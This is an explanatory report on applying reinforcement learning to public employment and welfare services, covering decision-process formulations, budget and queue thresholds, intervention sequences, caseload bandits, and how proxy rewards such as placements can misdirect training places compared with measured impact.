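# Reinforcement learning in public employment and welfare services: choosing interventions over time and the problem of proxy rewards

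## What employment and welfare services decide, and what reinforcement learning adds

A public employment service (PES) is the state agency that registers unemployed people and helps them find work. Many of these agencies also pay unemployment benefit and check that claimants meet its conditions. Welfare agencies do similar work with rent support, disability benefits and family services. In all of these agencies, staff with limited time and money repeatedly decide whom to help, what help to give and when.

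Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for repeated decisions like these. A computer searches for a rule that picks an action in each situation so as to maximize the total of a chosen measure of success over time. Economists have proposed such rules for allocating training places and similar help. These rules can take future effects into account in ways that a busy caseworker cannot easily manage. They will also raise the chosen measure by any available means, including ones the agency never wanted, so the choice of measure matters as much as the learning.

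### A job centre's decisions

Someone who loses a job first registers, online or at a counter, and staff assess how much help the person needs. The counsellor and client then write an individual action plan, a list of steps such as applications to send or a certificate to get, which they revisit at later meetings. After that, the counsellor can suggest vacancies, send the client on a course, offer an employer a subsidy for hiring the client, or do nothing until the next meeting. Doing nothing can be reasonable because many people find work without help. People who receive benefits must usually attend meetings and apply for jobs, and those who don't can lose part of the payment as a sanction.

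Practice varies a good deal across the 32 European services surveyed in *Trends in PES* (Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). In Norway, a computer proposes a category for each jobseeker and a counsellor has to confirm it, while in Germany the counsellor and client draw up the action plan together in person.

The services are more alike in being short of resources. In the same survey, 24 of the 32 services named limited staff as a challenge, 23 named larger caseloads, and 20 had fewer staff in 2025 than in 2023. The services' spending, adjusted for inflation, fell fairly steadily from 2010 to a low in 2023. OECD countries, which are mostly rich, spend on average 0.62% of GDP on employment services and programmes, according to the OECD's *Employment services* page, and about a quarter of that goes on running the services themselves. Spending varies widely. In 2021, Denmark, the Netherlands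 and New Zealand spent over 1.5% of GDP, while the United States and Chile spent under 0.1%. Meanwhile, governments are widening the group that the services must reach to include workers at risk of losing their jobs and people who have stopped looking for work, according to the OECD's *Reforms of Active Labour Market Policies to Meet Evolving Labour Market Needs* (2026).

Because resources are scarce, a decision about one client affects what is available to others. For example, a course place given to one client in March is not available to another who registers in June. A counsellor who judges each case on its own merits will tend to overlook this effect.

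### One client's path as a decision problem

Maria, an imaginary client, is a 46-year-old warehouse worker who registers in January. At the first meeting, the counsellor knows her age, last job, qualifications and time out of work, as well as the date and how much of the year's training budget remains. Together, these facts form the **state**, which is what is known when a decision is made. The **action** is the intervention the counsellor picks, which might be a forklift course, a monthly meeting, a wage subsidy or nothing.

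A **policy** is a rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, for every state. "Offer the course to anyone without a certificate who has been out of work for three months, as long as a tenth of the budget remains" is part of a policy. In this report, "public policy" or "the programme" refers to government policy. By April, Maria has been unemployed for three more months, she may have a certificate, and the budget is smaller. The policy then gives the next action for this new state.

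The **reward** is a number whose total over time the policy is built to maximize. Suppose it is 1 for each month Maria has paid work and 0 for each month she doesn't. The **discount factor**, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a result one period later counts compared with the same result now.

The discount factor can determine which intervention is chosen. Maria's next two years might go in one of two ways. In the first, the counsellor steers her straight into a temporary job, and she works in months 1 to 12 and then not at all. In the second, she takes a course, starts work in month 9 and stays in work through month 24. She works 12 months in the first case and 16 in the second. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, the discounted totals are 11.4 for the temporary job and 13.7 for the course, so the course scores higher. With a factor of 0.95, they are 9.2 and 7.4,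 so the temporary job scores higher.

Put together, these pieces make a Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning. It consists of the possible states, the actions, the rewards, and the probability of moving to each next state given the present state and action. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, define the value of following a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s$ as the average discounted total of the rewards:

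$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots\right]$$

Here $R_1$ is the reward in the first period, $R_2$ the reward in the second and so on, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the ways events might turn out when the process starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The best policy is the one with the highest value. Gazi and colleagues also interpret $\gamma$ as the chance that the process continues for one more period. The effective time horizon is then $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 20 months for a monthly factor of 0.95 and 100 months for 0.99.

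"Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the present state and action are known, earlier history doesn't improve the forecast of what comes next. For a jobseeker, this is plausible only if the state includes the relevant history, such as past courses and the length of the unemployment spell. Gazi and colleagues point out that putting the whole history into the state always makes the assumption true, but it also makes the state enormous. Facts that aren't in any record are harder to handle. For example, the counsellor may not know that Maria is caring for a sick parent. A model that allows for such hidden facts is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

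When there are few states, a computer can find the best policy exactly by working backwards from the last period. Real client records contain too many combinations of details for that. In reinforcement learning, the program instead follows some policy, in the world or in a simulation, records the rewards, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher ones.

### Outcome level, impact and proxy reward

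Maria's 16 months in work are an **outcome level**, which is what happened to a person after an intervention, regardless of what would have happened without it. The **impact** is the difference between a person's outcome with the intervention and without it. Suppose that with no help at all Maria would have found a lasting job in month 5. She would then have had 20 months of work by the end of the second year, so the impact of the course would be minus four months. The job centre's records would still show a client who took a course and got a job.

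Nobody can observe both versions of Maria's two years, so researchers estimate impact by comparing groups, ideally ones made similar by random assignment. Adusumilli, Geiecke and Schilter (2022), in *Dynamically Optimal Treatment Allocation Using Reinforcement Learning*, build this comparison into the reward. In their model, the reward is zero when a person is not treated and equals the treatment's expected effect when they are.

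A **proxy reward** is a measurable stand-in for the result an agency wants. An agency may want Maria to have steady, decently paid work for years, but this spring it can only count whether she gets a job within 90 days. Services set both kinds of target. When Jalvingh and colleagues asked about objectives for 2025, eight services named movement off the register into employment, and four named a move into sustainable employment. Movement off the register is quicker to count, but a job that ends after a month can raise it. The same problem arises outside employment services. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) reviews the first five years of *SAHELI*, a system that helps a maternal health programme decide which mothers to contact. One of its lessons is the importance of tracking impact beyond easy intermediate measures, such as how much mothers listen to the programme's messages, because the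 final aim is to improve their health behaviour.

### Profiling, targeting, bandits and full reinforcement learning

Job centres and researchers use several statistical methods that are easy to mistake for one another. They differ in what they compute.

The OECD's *Statistical profiling in public employment services* describes profiling as using statistical models to predict a jobseeker's likelihood of becoming long-term unemployed. Estonia's tool, OTT, is typical in estimating the chance that a client enters work within a set time. Pieterson (2025), in *Opportunities of AI within PES processes and services*, reports that the best model OTT's developers tested had an AUC of 0.717, meaning that it correctly ranks a person who found work against one who did not about 72 times in 100. Plain logistic regression, a decades-old technique, reached 0.703. An entry in the OECD's AI Policy Navigator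 credits the same tool with over 95% "prediction accuracy", but that figure is self-reported, and accuracy is a different measure from AUC. When almost everyone has the same outcome, even a useless model that always predicts that outcome will have high accuracy.

A successor, OTT2, updates the risk as a client's circumstances change. In a 2026 pilot, roughly the 20% of new registrants with the lowest risk no longer have to attend counselling. The agency made that decision, not the risk model. It is probably sensible, since people who will soon find work anyway have little to gain from counselling. For high-risk clients, the score is a poor guide to who should get counselling, because it shows need but not whether counselling would help.

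Welfare agencies also profile people. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania now uses a model to identify people facing eviction who are at high risk of homelessness. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts this with the usual first-come, first-served handling of rental assistance, and estimates that the model would find 28% of the people who become homeless after being overlooked by the existing process. Profiling is contentious, and some governments have withdrawn their systems.

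One-off targeting estimates how each programme would affect each kind of person and assigns programmes accordingly. For Maria, this would mean comparing her expected months in work after a course, a subsidised job or neither, and choosing the option with the most. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) does this for unemployed people in Switzerland. It builds on earlier studies of shallow policy trees, which sort clients into programmes using a handful of yes-or-no questions. One of those studies, by Cockx, Lechner and Bollens, estimated from past records that such trees would have produced better outcomes in Belgium than either the caseworkers' actual assignments or random ones. The method covers only one choice, so it doesn't determine what Maria should get if the course fails.

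A bandit is a learning method for repeated choices that balances trying different options against using the best one so far. Suppose a job centre has three versions of a letter inviting clients to a meeting and does not know which works best. It first sends each version to a third of its clients, then sends more of whichever brings in the most people, while still occasionally trying the others. A contextual bandit also takes the client's characteristics into account, so school-leavers and older workers may end up with different letters. Researchers in Jordan used a method of this family to choose between cash, information and a nudge for jobseekers, in an experiment that *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) re-analyses. Gazi and colleagues describe a contextual bandit as a Markov decision process that lasts one step, in which the action affects the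 reward but not the next state. This is roughly true of a letter but not of a six-month course, which changes the client's record and uses up money.

A dynamic treatment regime falls between targeting and full reinforcement learning. It is a sequence of rules for choosing each person's next intervention based on their history so far. *Evaluating Program Sequences with Double Machine Learning* (2025) uses Swiss data to compare short sequences in which people first enter one programme, and only those still unemployed enter a second. The outcome is the number of months in employment over the 30 months from the start of the second period.

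Full reinforcement learning deals with long sequences of decisions in which each action changes what comes next for the client, the agency or both. Adusumilli and colleagues give the clearest job-training example. They used data from a randomised trial of training under the Job Training Partnership Act, a former US federal programme, to simulate a planner who meets unemployed people one at a time and has a fixed budget, which shrinks with each person approved for training. In this simulation, a rule that took the remaining budget into account delivered up to 24% more welfare than one that ignored it. A standard bandit does not track the remaining budget, which does not affect how any client fares but limits whom the planner can help later. The planner also could not have learned from results along the way, as a bandit does, because the trial's outcomes took three years to arrive.

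### How far services use these methods

No public employment service appears to run a full reinforcement-learning policy, based on evidence published up to October 2026. The surveys behind this statement could have missed a small or unannounced pilot, but their findings about what the services use are consistent.

Pieterson's inventory from late 2023 covers 34 AI applications in 11 European services, 22 of them in production. Most are classifiers that score jobseekers or language models that read CVs and vacancies, and a few are newer generative tools. Sweden, France and Flanders account for 17 of the 22. Jalvingh and colleagues found that 19 of 32 services used AI by 2025, for example in chatbots, job matching and document recognition. The European Commission's *Trends in PES* (2026), a news summary of that survey, gives 63% for profiling and matching alone, which is inconsistent with the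 survey's 60% for AI of any kind. The OECD's *A new dawn for public employment services* put the share at half of its members' services in 2024, with matching as the most common use. The worldwide figure looks much lower. WAPES, the world association of these agencies, reports in *Public employment services urged to boost response to labour market shocks* (2026) that only 4% use AI tools such as chatbots. Differences in sample and in what counts as AI probably explain much of the gap.

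Recent research with the services also stays close to matching. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with France Travail, the French employment service, on rules for recommending vacancies, and report substantial gains for jobseekers. These rules determine which jobs a person sees, but not what help the person gets or when. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a job-search exercise that simulates a worker deciding which of 56 types of job offer to accept, without modelling the agency.

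The most similar system already in use is SAHELI. It uses a restless bandit, which models many people whose situations change whether or not they are helped, when only a few can be helped each period. This fits a counsellor's caseload fairly well. Researchers have also run field trials with jobseekers and refugees, including the Jordan experiment and a trial of refugee placement, but trials are temporary, and a service that adopts a policy has to deal with its effects for as long as the policy is in place.

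One obstacle to using reinforcement learning is that its decisions can be hard to explain. The Flemish employment service built Jobnet, a neural-network matching engine that performed well against the alternatives. But staff could not tell why it made a given match or advise clients on how to get a better one, so the service replaced it with a simpler combination of small models. A policy that denies a client a course now because someone else might benefit more from it later would be even harder to explain to that client.

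The other obstacle is reinforcement learning itself. Gazi and colleagues observe that it has done best where a program can practise at length, in the target environment or a faithful simulator, and where that environment changes little. A job centre offers neither condition. Each client goes through a given spell of unemployment only once, and a recession or a new benefit law can change everyone's chances of finding work before the first results are in.

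## Writing down the decision problem: people, budgets and time

Before a computer can search for a policy, someone has to specify what the state contains, which actions are available and how each action affects the next state. Three formulations cover most of the decisions an employment or welfare service makes. The dynamic treatment regime is for a single client, the restless bandit is for a whole caseload, and an arrival model tracks the agency's budget or queue as clients register one after another.

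| Formulation | State | Action | Transition | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival model | The client at the desk, the money or places left (or the length of the queue), and the date | Help this client or not | Helping uses up money or lengthens the queue, and the next client is a fresh draw from the population | Training budgets, course places, waiting lists |
| Dynamic treatment regime | One client's past interventions and results | This client's next intervention | The intervention changes the client's record, including whether they are still unemployed | Action plans, follow-up courses, the timing of benefit cuts |
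| Restless bandit | The situation of every client in the caseload | Which few clients to contact this week | Every client's situation may change, with different odds for those contacted and those left alone | Check-in calls, reminders, follow-up visits |

### Clients who arrive one after another

The job-training model of Adusumilli and colleagues is an arrival model. Its state has three parts: the client's characteristics $x$, the remaining budget $z$ and the date $t$. The action $a$ is 1 if the planner pays for training and 0 otherwise. If training costs $c$, the budget changes by a simple rule:

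$$z' = \begin{cases} z - c & \text{if } a = 1 \text{ and money remains} \\ z & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The planner knows in advance how spending changes the budget, so the main unknown is how much each kind of client gains from training. The date moves forward by the random wait until the next person registers, and that person is drawn at random, independently of the current client. The value of keeping money for later therefore depends only on the budget and the date, which makes the problem much smaller.

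The same structure fits other constraints. The agency may have a one-off grant, an annual budget that expires, or a steady income with a limit on borrowing. It may be short of time instead of money, as when clients queue to see a caseworker, and then $z$ is the length of the queue.

A simpler approach treats the allocation as a single decision. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) considers an employment agency that must distribute training within a budget while reaching a minimum share of the unemployed. The results support greedy rules, which repeatedly pick the most promising remaining candidate. The single-decision approach suits a course with one application deadline, when the agency knows all the candidates, but counsellors who assign training throughout the year don't know who will register later.

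Arrival models usually assume that the policy doesn't affect who registers or when. Adusumilli and colleagues consider this reasonable for unemployment, since people mostly lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to the training on offer. The assumption is less convincing for a generous programme that people hear about from friends. *Adaptive Multi-Round Allocation with Stochastic Arrivals* (2026) drops it in a model of recruitment over several rounds, where today's allocations change who arrives later. The planner then has to forecast how each decision affects future demand as well as the budget.

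### Holding one training place for three weeks

Suppose a job centre has one training place left and three weeks to fill it. One client arrives each week and doesn't come back if refused. Half the clients would gain 4 weeks of work from the course and half would gain 10, and the counsellor can tell the two groups apart. The weekly discount factor is 0.95.

Backward induction starts with the last decision, where there is no future to consider, and works towards the first.

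- **Week 3.** An unused place is worth nothing after this week, so the client who arrives gets it. The average gain is $\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 4 = 7$.
- **Week 2.** Keeping the place is worth $0.95 \times 7 = 6.65$. That is more than 4 and less than 10, so the counsellor gives the place to a high-gain client and refuses a low-gain one. The value is $\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 6.65 = 8.325$.
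- **Week 1.** Keeping the place is worth $0.95 \times 8.325 \approx 7.91$, so the counsellor again gives it only to a high-gain client. The value is $\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 7.91 \approx 8.95$.

Giving the place to the first arrival yields only 7. Holding it for a high-gain client until the last week raises the chance that one gets it from one half to seven eighths.

The value of keeping the place acts as a minimum gain that a client must offer to get it. This minimum depends on both the date and the number of places left:

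| Places left | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7.91 | 6.65 | 0 |
| Two | 5.06 | 0 | 0 |

If two places are left in week 2, both can be filled because only two clients are still to come. With two places left in week 1, the service would still have to refuse a low-gain client, although the advantage of refusing is much smaller than when only one place remains.

If the discount factor were below about 0.57 a week, keeping the place free would never be worth as much as 4, so the centre would do best to serve the first arrival. In general, only a patient planner waits for the clients who gain most instead of helping anyone who gains at all.

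### Queues and full calendars

A spent training grant is gone, but a counsellor's calendar frees up as meetings finish. Hu, Li and Wager (2025), in *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems*, study this kind of capacity, mainly with hospitals in mind. They show that the best policy treats a person with characteristics $x$ when the system is in state $s$ if

$$\tau(x, s) > c_s$$

Here $\tau(x,s)$ is the person's own expected gain from treatment, and $c_s$ is the expected loss that the now busier system causes for everyone who arrives later. This loss is a shadow cost, meaning a cost that nobody is billed for, and it plays the same role as the minimum gain in the training example.

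Hu and colleagues explain why the obvious alternative, treating everyone who would gain anything, goes wrong even when the agency estimates each person's gain with the current queue in mind. People who would benefit only slightly join the queue and delay others who would benefit a lot. In a job centre, a long interview with someone who needs only a little advice on a CV could delay a meeting with someone about to lose their home. Treating everyone who gains is still right if treatment hardly affects the queue, or if waiting does people no harm.

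In their empirical studies, estimating the thresholds from past data produced considerably better long-run results than treating everyone who would benefit, and better results than general-purpose reinforcement learning. Applying the method to employment services calls for care, partly because it assumes that the mix of clients and the effects of treatment stay the same. An agency would therefore need to re-estimate its thresholds after a wave of layoffs.

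### Money that expires at the end of the year

The week 3 decision in the example rests on the assumption that an unused place has no value. Many public budgets work this way because the agency loses whatever it hasn't spent by the end of the year. As the deadline approaches, the minimum gain that justifies using a place falls, and the best policy may be to help as many people as possible before the money expires.

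In the 1980s and early 1990s, West German employment offices couldn't carry unspent training money into the next year or move it to other programmes, and their next budget depended mainly on past spending. Fitzenberger, Furdas and Sajons (2016), in *End-of-Year Spending and the Long-Run Employment Effects of Training Programs*, compared local offices that had a lot of money left at midyear with offices that had little. Unemployed people served by the offices with more money left were more likely to enter training after the summer holidays, whatever their own circumstances.

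Training did not make people more likely to be in work later if they got a place only because the office had money to use up. Across all participants, training raised the chance of being employed in the long run by an average of 12 percentage points. Fitzenberger and colleagues conclude that people were matched less well to courses when spare money prompted the placement.

These estimates assume that leftover money affects later employment only through training. That assumption could fail if, for example, offices had money left because the local job market was good. The researchers controlled for local unemployment and lasting differences between regions, which reduces this concern. They had no monthly budget figures for individual offices, so they had to infer each office's surplus from its past numbers of trainees.

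The German case suggests that the decision problem should put a realistic value on unspent money. If the job centre could keep its training place for next month's clients, for whom it would be worth 5 weeks of work, the counsellor should refuse it to a client who would gain only 4 weeks, even in week 3. If the rules make the money expire, a policy can spend it earlier on people who gain more, but it can't make a poor late placement useful. The rule itself may need changing, which is for the government to decide.

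### Fixed rules and rules that change

A **stationary** policy applies the same rule all year, so its decisions depend only on the client's characteristics. The decisions of a **non-stationary** policy also depend on the money left or the date. The best policy for the training place is non-stationary, because it refuses a client who would gain 4 in week 1 or 2 but accepts such a client in week 3.

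The job centre could instead use one of two stationary rules. Giving the place to whoever comes first yields 7 weeks of work. Giving it only to a high-gain client yields about 8.50, because there is a one-in-eight chance that no such client comes and the place stays empty. The non-stationary policy yields 8.95, so either stationary rule yields at least 0.45 weeks less, or about 5%. In the US job-training simulation, the difference reached 24%.

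Fixed rules also work badly when income is steady. An agency could choose a rule under which spending equals income on average, but the number of eligible clients would still vary by chance from month to month, and Adusumilli and colleagues point out that the balance would then drift. The agency might accumulate money it could have used, or stay at its borrowing limit for long periods, unable to help anyone. A policy that responds to the balance avoids both problems.

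Even so, an agency may have good reasons to accept a fixed rule:

- **Publication.** A fixed rule fits in a leaflet. Government agencies often have to disclose the rules they use, and it is hard for a client to check a rule that changes with every euro spent.
- **Equal treatment.** Under the non-stationary policy, two clients with identical circumstances get different answers because one registered two weeks earlier. This may be unlawful, or may simply seem unfair.
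- **Timing of claims.** If clients know that the centre becomes less selective in week 3, some will wait until then to register. The numbers above would then be wrong, since they assume that arrivals don't depend on the policy. A fixed rule removes this reason to wait.

The agency restricts the search to a **policy class**, a set of rules it has judged acceptable, and the computer finds the best rule in that set. One common class is a points system, in which each characteristic adds or subtracts points, anyone above a cutoff qualifies, and the computer chooses the points and the cutoff. Another class contains rules that change only on set dates, such as the start of each quarter. The agency can publish such a rule in advance, although people who register near a change may still have reason to wait.

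Adusumilli and colleagues recommend computing the best policy both with and without the restriction. The agency can then see how much benefit it would lose by using a simple rule and decide whether the rule's advantages justify the loss. I would make this comparison standard practice, because without it an agency can't tell whether it is giving up 1% of the benefit or 20%.

### One client through several stages

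An arrival model usually makes one decision about each person, which is not enough for someone like Maria, the warehouse worker, who may need a course in spring and something else in summer. According to *Evaluating Program Sequences with Double Machine Learning*, two thirds of unemployed people in Switzerland enter a programme within their first year out of work, and about 60% of those take part in more than one.

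Dynamic treatment regimes are designed for choosing interventions over time. Sakaguchi (2025), in *Robust Learning for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Observational Data*, defines the state at each stage as the person's history, which includes all earlier interventions and everything recorded about the person so far. The aim is to maximize the expected total of outcomes across all stages, although an agency can instead count only the final outcome.

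Backward induction works here too. The computer first finds the best final intervention for every possible history. It then finds the best intervention one stage earlier, assuming the best final one will follow, and continues back to the start. A short course with little effect on its own can be a good first step if it makes the next programme work better.

There is some evidence that the order of programmes matters. *Evaluating Program Sequences with Double Machine Learning* describes an Austrian study by Lechner and Wiehler in which job-search assistance worked better after a qualification programme than before it. Two qualification programmes in a row also did better than one. But a Swedish study by Vikström, which measured how long people stayed unemployed, found no substantial advantage in a second programme, so a service should not assume that more stages are better.

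The later rules must allow for people who leave. Some clients find a job during the first course, so the rule should be "a second course for those still unemployed" rather than "two courses in a row for everyone". This is closer to what a caseworker would do, and it is easier to evaluate because the records contain many people treated that way.

The formulation also covers benefit cuts. Some countries reduce unemployment benefit after a set time. Sakaguchi treats choosing that time for each person as a stopping problem, where the only decision at each stage is whether to stop paying the full amount. The policy class can also be restricted, for example to shallow trees like those in the Belgian targeting study, or to rules that use only part of the history.

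A dynamic treatment regime normally does not account for other clients. The Swiss analysis assumes that one person's programme has no effect on anyone else's results. That is reasonable when courses have room, but if they are full, it may be impossible to give every client the sequence that is best for them.

### A caseload with few appointments

Suppose a counsellor has 100 clients and time to phone 10 of them each week. Among the 90 who don't get a call, some will find work, some will give up looking and others will start looking again on their own. These changes make the bandit restless, whereas in the classic version an option that nobody chooses stays in the same state.

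The problem is hard because even if each client is either searching for work or not, 100 clients can be in $2^{100}$ joint states, or about $10^{30}$. Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, reviews proofs that the problem is intractable in general, even when state changes are not random. The usual remedy is to compute a score, called an index, for each client separately. The counsellor then calls the 10 clients with the highest scores, which is often close to the best possible policy. The best-known index is the Whittle index, which researchers have used to choose whom to call in a health programme in India.

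Niño-Mora and Pellitero García (2026), in *A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence*, give a version that is easy to adapt. They model patients who may stop taking their medicine, and whose situation staff discover only on contacting them. The state is therefore a probability $x$ that the patient has lapsed. If $p$ is the chance of lapsing in a given period and $q$ the chance of recovering without help, then

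$$x' = \begin{cases} p & \text{after a contact} \\ p + (1 - p - q)\,x & \text{without one} \end{cases}$$

For a jobseeker, a lapse would mean having stopped looking for work. With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.1$, the probability that the person has lapsed is 0.20 in the week after a call, 0.34 a week later and 0.44 the week after that. It levels off at 0.67 if nobody calls again.

The value of a call depends on how often a client starts and stops searching, as well as on the chance that they have lapsed. Suppose two clients each have a 50% chance of having stopped. The first changes slowly, with $p$ and $q$ both 0.1, and the second changes often, with both at 0.4. If each gets only one call and the weekly discount factor is 0.95, the call adds about 2.1 weeks of job search for the first client and 0.6 for the second. The second client would probably have started again soon without the call, and may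 well stop again soon after it. In simulations by Niño-Mora and Pellitero García, policies based only on the immediate gain sometimes did much worse than index policies when staff could contact few people.

The model fits reminders and check-in calls well, because each contact is short and similar to the others. It fits expensive courses less well, because they differ from one another and use up a budget. It also assumes that each client's situation changes independently of the others', which isn't true if clients are applying for the same few vacancies.

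### What goes wrong when the state leaves something out

A policy can't respond to a fact that isn't in its state. Suppose a course is full half the time. It adds 10 weeks of work if a client can start at once, but a client who has to wait for a place ends up 2 weeks worse off. A job club, a group that meets to help its members look for work, always adds 3 weeks.

If the state doesn't include the number of free places, the course gives an average of $\tfrac12 \times 10 - \tfrac12 \times 2 = 4$ weeks of work per client. This is more than the job club gives, so the policy sends everyone to the course. If the state does include the number, the policy sends clients to the course when there is room and to the job club when there isn't, for an average of $\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 3 = 6.5$ weeks. Clients therefore lose an average of 2.5 weeks of work each when the state omits this number,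 which the course provider already has.

Leaving a sanction out of the data does harm in a different way. Suppose Maria missed two meetings in March and lost part of her benefit. Her counsellor considers this when choosing her next programme, and whatever caused her to miss the meetings may also make it harder for her to find work. If the data don't include the sanction, the programmes that counsellors choose for people like her will look less effective than they are. A policy learned from those records may then avoid a programme that works.

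Adjusting for what the agency knew at registration doesn't solve this, because the sanction came later and the first programme may have contributed to it. Statisticians call the problem dynamic confounding. To deal with it, the Swiss analysis used facts recorded between the two stages, including sanction days, cancelled appointments, job applications, earnings and sickness.

An agency can't include everything, however. Five programmes over five periods give 3,125 possible sequences, even before adding personal details. The Swiss study covered 191,619 people, but too few of them followed most sequences to analyse more than two periods. An agency should start with facts that could change what it offers, such as whether a course has room, and leave out the rest.

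## Choosing the reward: what to count, for how long, and against what comparison

A policy whose state includes the number of free course places can still fill them with the wrong people if the agency has chosen its reward badly. For an agency that makes one main decision about each client, a sound reward is the expected impact on a person with that record, minus a charge for the cost:

$$r(x,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(a) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,\right] - \lambda\, c(a), \qquad Y = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} y_t$$

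Here $x$ is the person's record and $a$ is the intervention. $Y(a)$ is the person's total result with the intervention, and $Y(0)$ is the total without it. Each total is a discounted sum of $y_t$, the result in month $t$, which might be 1 for a month in paid work and 0 otherwise. $T$ is the number of months that count, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The intervention costs $c(a)$ euros, and $\lambda$ converts euros into months of work. The agency has to settle all of these terms, and its choices can change who gets a place on a course.

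### Which result to count

Agencies often measure outcomes with data they already hold. *Locking in or Pushing out* (Lafférs and Štefánik, 2024) measured whether young jobseekers in Slovakia were absent from the unemployment register three years after signing on. This outcome is easy to measure, but it counts a client who has given up looking for work the same as one with a job.

A programme can also do well on one measure of success and badly on another. Graduate practice is a Slovak scheme that gives young people work experience and a small allowance. According to the earlier evaluations that Lafférs and Štefánik review, it moderately raised participants' employment but lowered their earnings. Rewarding employment would therefore favour expanding the scheme, while rewarding earnings would favour shrinking it. The same review links strict monitoring and benefit sanctions to faster returns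 to work, but with lower wages and a risk that people leave the labour force.

Earnings reflect hours and pay as well as whether someone has a job, but a reward in euros will favour people who can earn a lot. Job stability takes longer to observe, and a simple way to include it is to count time in work instead of job starts. *Active labor market policies for the long-term unemployed* (Goller, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) counts days in regular employment over three years, so a job that ends after a month adds only about 30 days.

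Benefit savings are a poor measure of success on their own. An agency can increase them by making benefits harder to claim, and each euro it saves is a euro that a client doesn't receive. Savings fit better in the budget, where they can pay for more help. Wellbeing is closer to what many services want for their clients, but administrative records don't measure it. An agency would have to survey people, including those who have left the register, and some won't answer. It could still survey a sample each year to check that a policy that raises employment isn't making people's lives worse.

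If the reward combines several results, someone has to decide how much a month of work is worth relative to, say, €100 of monthly pay. That is a political judgement, and so is weighting some people's gains more than others'.

### Placements or extra jobs

Suppose an agency has 100 training places and two groups of clients who could fill them. The figures show how many people out of every 100 find work:

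| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Without training | 70 | 20 |
| With training | 72 | 32 |
| Extra jobs from training | 2 | 12 |

If the reward counts placements, meaning trainees who find work, the system gives all the training places to group A, because 72 trainees would find work, compared with 32 in group B. If the reward measures impact, the system chooses group B, where training produces 12 extra jobs instead of 2. Choosing group A would still look like a success in the agency's own statistics, since almost three quarters of trainees would find work. US job-training agencies faced a similar incentive when the government judged them by targets of this kind.

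The placement count misranks the two options because it covers only the people who took the course. Suppose each group has 100 people and the agency counts all 200. If group A gets the training, 72 people in A and 20 in B find work, for a total of 92. If group B gets it, 70 people in A and 32 in B find work, for a total of 102. The full count ranks the two options in the same order as impact does.

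A policy may make several decisions about the same person. If Maria takes a course in spring and joins a job club in summer, adding up the separate impact of each would count some months twice. The agency can avoid this by giving a reward for every month that any client spends in work, whether or not the client got help. It must then keep counting people after they leave the register, and discouraging people with poor prospects from registering must not improve its total.

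The "without training" row has to come from a comparison group, and real differences are harder to see than those in the table. Goller and colleagues used records of about 300,000 unemployed people on means-tested benefits in Germany. Men who entered programmes had worked an average of 293 days in the previous five years, compared with 224 for men who didn't. Goller and colleagues report that people with weaker work histories generally gained more, although they found no clear pattern when they grouped people by days worked.

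In the same study, caseworkers' assignments to programmes did no better than random ones. Assigning people by the programmes' estimated impact on them would have raised the effect by 14% among those whose programme changed, and a simple, transparent rule would have raised it by 6%. These are estimates from past records, so they show what an impact reward might achieve if the estimates are right.

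### Lock-in and the length of the window

People on a training course have less time to look for work, and some turn down jobs to finish it. Economists call this **lock-in**. Because of it, training often lowers employment at first, even when it raises employment later.

Suppose a four-month course lowers a client's chance of being in work by 20 percentage points in each of those months and raises it by 10 points in every month afterwards. After six months, the client has lost an average of 0.6 months of work. The client breaks even at month 12 and is 2.4 months ahead by month 36. A policy trained on a six-month reward would learn never to offer this course, while a three-year reward would favour it.

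The Slovak study shows how much the answer also depends on the comparison. Lafférs and Štefánik followed 57,716 people aged 15 to 29 who registered in 2016. They compared clients who trained in their first six months, and then stayed unemployed without joining another programme, with two sets of similar people who joined no programme at all:

| Training | Compared with 12 months of unemployment | Compared with leaving the register in months 7 to 12 |
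|---|---|---|
| One course in the first six months | +6 points | 0 |
| A course in each half of the year | +14 points | +6 points |

The figures are differences in the chance of being off the register three years later. A single course therefore helped clients who would otherwise have stayed unemployed all year, but was no better than a fairly quick exit. Leaving the register in months 7 to 12 raised that chance by 6 percentage points compared with staying on it, so quick exits have some lasting value.

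A counsellor doesn't know in advance which of these comparisons applies, so the right baseline is a forecast that weighs both possibilities. For someone with an even chance of leaving in months 7 to 12, the benefit of one course would be around 3 points. This is a rough guide, since the two estimates cover different mixes of clients.

The result for two courses needs more caution. The courses lasted only about four weeks and clients chose their own, so those who took two were unusually motivated. The researchers discarded about 95% of the observations in that comparison because those observations had no good match. The estimates also depend on the data containing everything that affected both programme choice and later employment.

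In Germany, lock-in was slight. Goller and colleagues attribute this partly to short programmes, most of which lasted less than three months, and partly to clients' low chances of finding work quickly anyway. They estimate that, over three years, programmes added 35 to 45 days of regular employment for men and 26 to 54 for women. The length of the window still matters. For women, the effect of private placement services grew quickly in the first year and then held fairly steady at 1.6 to 2 extra days of work a month, so most of the three-year gain came after the first year. The monthly benefit of a programme that addressed clients' skills and other obstacles to employment was still rising in month 36, so even a reward measured over three years may undervalue it.

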